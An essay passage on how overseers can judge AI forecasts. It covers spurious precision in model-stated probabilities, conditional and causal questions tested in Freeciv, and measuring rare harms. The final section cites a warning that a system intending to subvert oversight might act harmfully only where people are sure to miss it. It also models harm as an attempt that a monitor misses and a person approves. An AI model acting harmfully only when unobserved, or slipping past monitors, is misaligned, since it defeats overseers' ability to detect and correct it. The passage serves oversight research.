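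A forecast that isn't a round number is not proof of careful judgment either. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that language models give to each integer when asked for a random one. The study compared 15 base models, trained only to continue text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. Leaving out the ends of the range, the base models picked multiples of ten about as often as they would if every integer were equally likely (0.92 to 1.12 times). The instruction-tuned versions almost never picked them (0 to 0.12 times). When asked for a number from 1 to 30 and made to begin its reply with "Answer:", one instruction-tuned model put practically all its probability on 17.

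A person who picks a random number may avoid 50 because it doesn't look random, and these models behave as if they had learned a similar habit. Ansari did not ask for probabilities of events, where models may well prefer round numbers instead. But the finding is a good reason not to treat 63% as more considered than 60%, since a model might write 63% only because it looks like a careful forecaster's number.

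The digits may come from combining several forecasts rather than directly from a language model. Metaculus reports that, according to its developer, the bot that won the spring tournament combines the results of several runs. An output of 61.7% could be the average of 55%, 60% and 70%, and such digits can be informative. A limit on extreme forecasts would make them less informative. If a developer stops a bot from going below 1%, its 1% may stand for any probability from 1% down to practically zero, and an overseer who reads it as the bot's actual estimate of the chance of a disaster could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

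### Forecasts that resolve late or never

All methods that use outcomes need questions that resolve soon, but many forecasts that people most want from AI systems do not resolve soon. Alexander describes conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a certain party wins the next election. If the party loses, the forecast never resolves. When the condition has a 10% chance of coming true, an overseer needs about 20,000 such questions to get 2,000 outcomes. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, so a good record on ordinary questions did not establish that their conditional forecasts were reliable.

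Causal questions are even harder. A party might win because the economy is already bad, in which case a crash after its victory is weak evidence about its policies. The overseer wants to know how the same country would have fared under the other party, which can never be observed. One approach is to have the AI system forecast what would happen under many combinations of circumstances, then compare the forecasts for combinations that differ only in who won. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations. An AI system can make that many forecasts, but most of the combinations will never occur.

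The institute's researchers are therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play on as often as they like. If a system estimates that a certain alliance raises the chance of victory from 62% to 65%, they can check by replaying each version a few thousand times. The approach rests on the assumption that a system which handles causal questions about the game as well as it handles ordinary ones will also do so in the real world. Alexander finds this plausible enough for the tests to count as preliminary evidence.

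Questions about AI itself often resolve on time, but forecasters' usual methods seem to fail on them. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year, and it did. One such miss proves little, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But Alexander describes a run of misses in the same direction. The run is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it would be if the questions were independent, since a single mistake about the speed of progress could explain all the misses. A single mistake could also distort every forecast about AI that a system makes, even if its record on other subjects is good.

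The study of a million questions supports the same conclusion. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened in 12 subject areas, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential ones. Someone has to judge whether a new question is similar enough to those a system has forecast well, but that judgment can be coarse. An overseer who can't tell a 62% chance from a 65% chance can still notice that a question about a new kind of weapon has little in common with past questions about interest rates.

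Overseers can also look for mistakes in a forecast about the distant future by watching how it changes before the outcome is known. A good forecaster's revisions are unpredictable, so if an AI system's estimate for 2050 rises a little every month for two years, that is evidence it should have started higher. A forecast that doesn't change may be right, or the system may be ignoring new information.

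### Rare harms

The chance that an AI system itself does something dangerous can be too small to measure by testing. If a system behaves well in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. A system with a one-in-a-million failure rate would still fail several times a day if it answered many millions of requests daily.

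More tests don't help if failures happen only outside the tests. The Alignment Project, a fund for AI safety research, warns that a system intending to subvert oversight might act harmfully only in the rare cases where people are sure to miss it. The fund supports work on low probability estimation, a problem that Wu and Hilton posed in 2025. Researchers start with a precise description of the inputs a model will receive, then try to estimate how often its output will have some property that random sampling would almost never find. They can examine the model itself instead of only counting its failures. But people still have to describe the inputs, and a description that leaves out dangerous situations will make the estimate too low.

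Overseers could instead estimate such a risk directly, but their answers might differ by orders of magnitude depending on whether they give percentages or odds. They may do better to break the risk into steps that are common enough to test. Suppose a harmful act requires an AI system to attempt it, a monitor to miss it and a person to approve it, each with an estimated chance of 10% given the steps before. The total is 0.1%. If the monitor actually misses 30% of attempts, the total is 0.3%. A few dozen staged attempts would probably reveal that error, while testing the whole chain would probably take thousands. But the staged attempts have to resemble those the system would really make, and someone has to judge whether the three steps cover every way the harm could happen.
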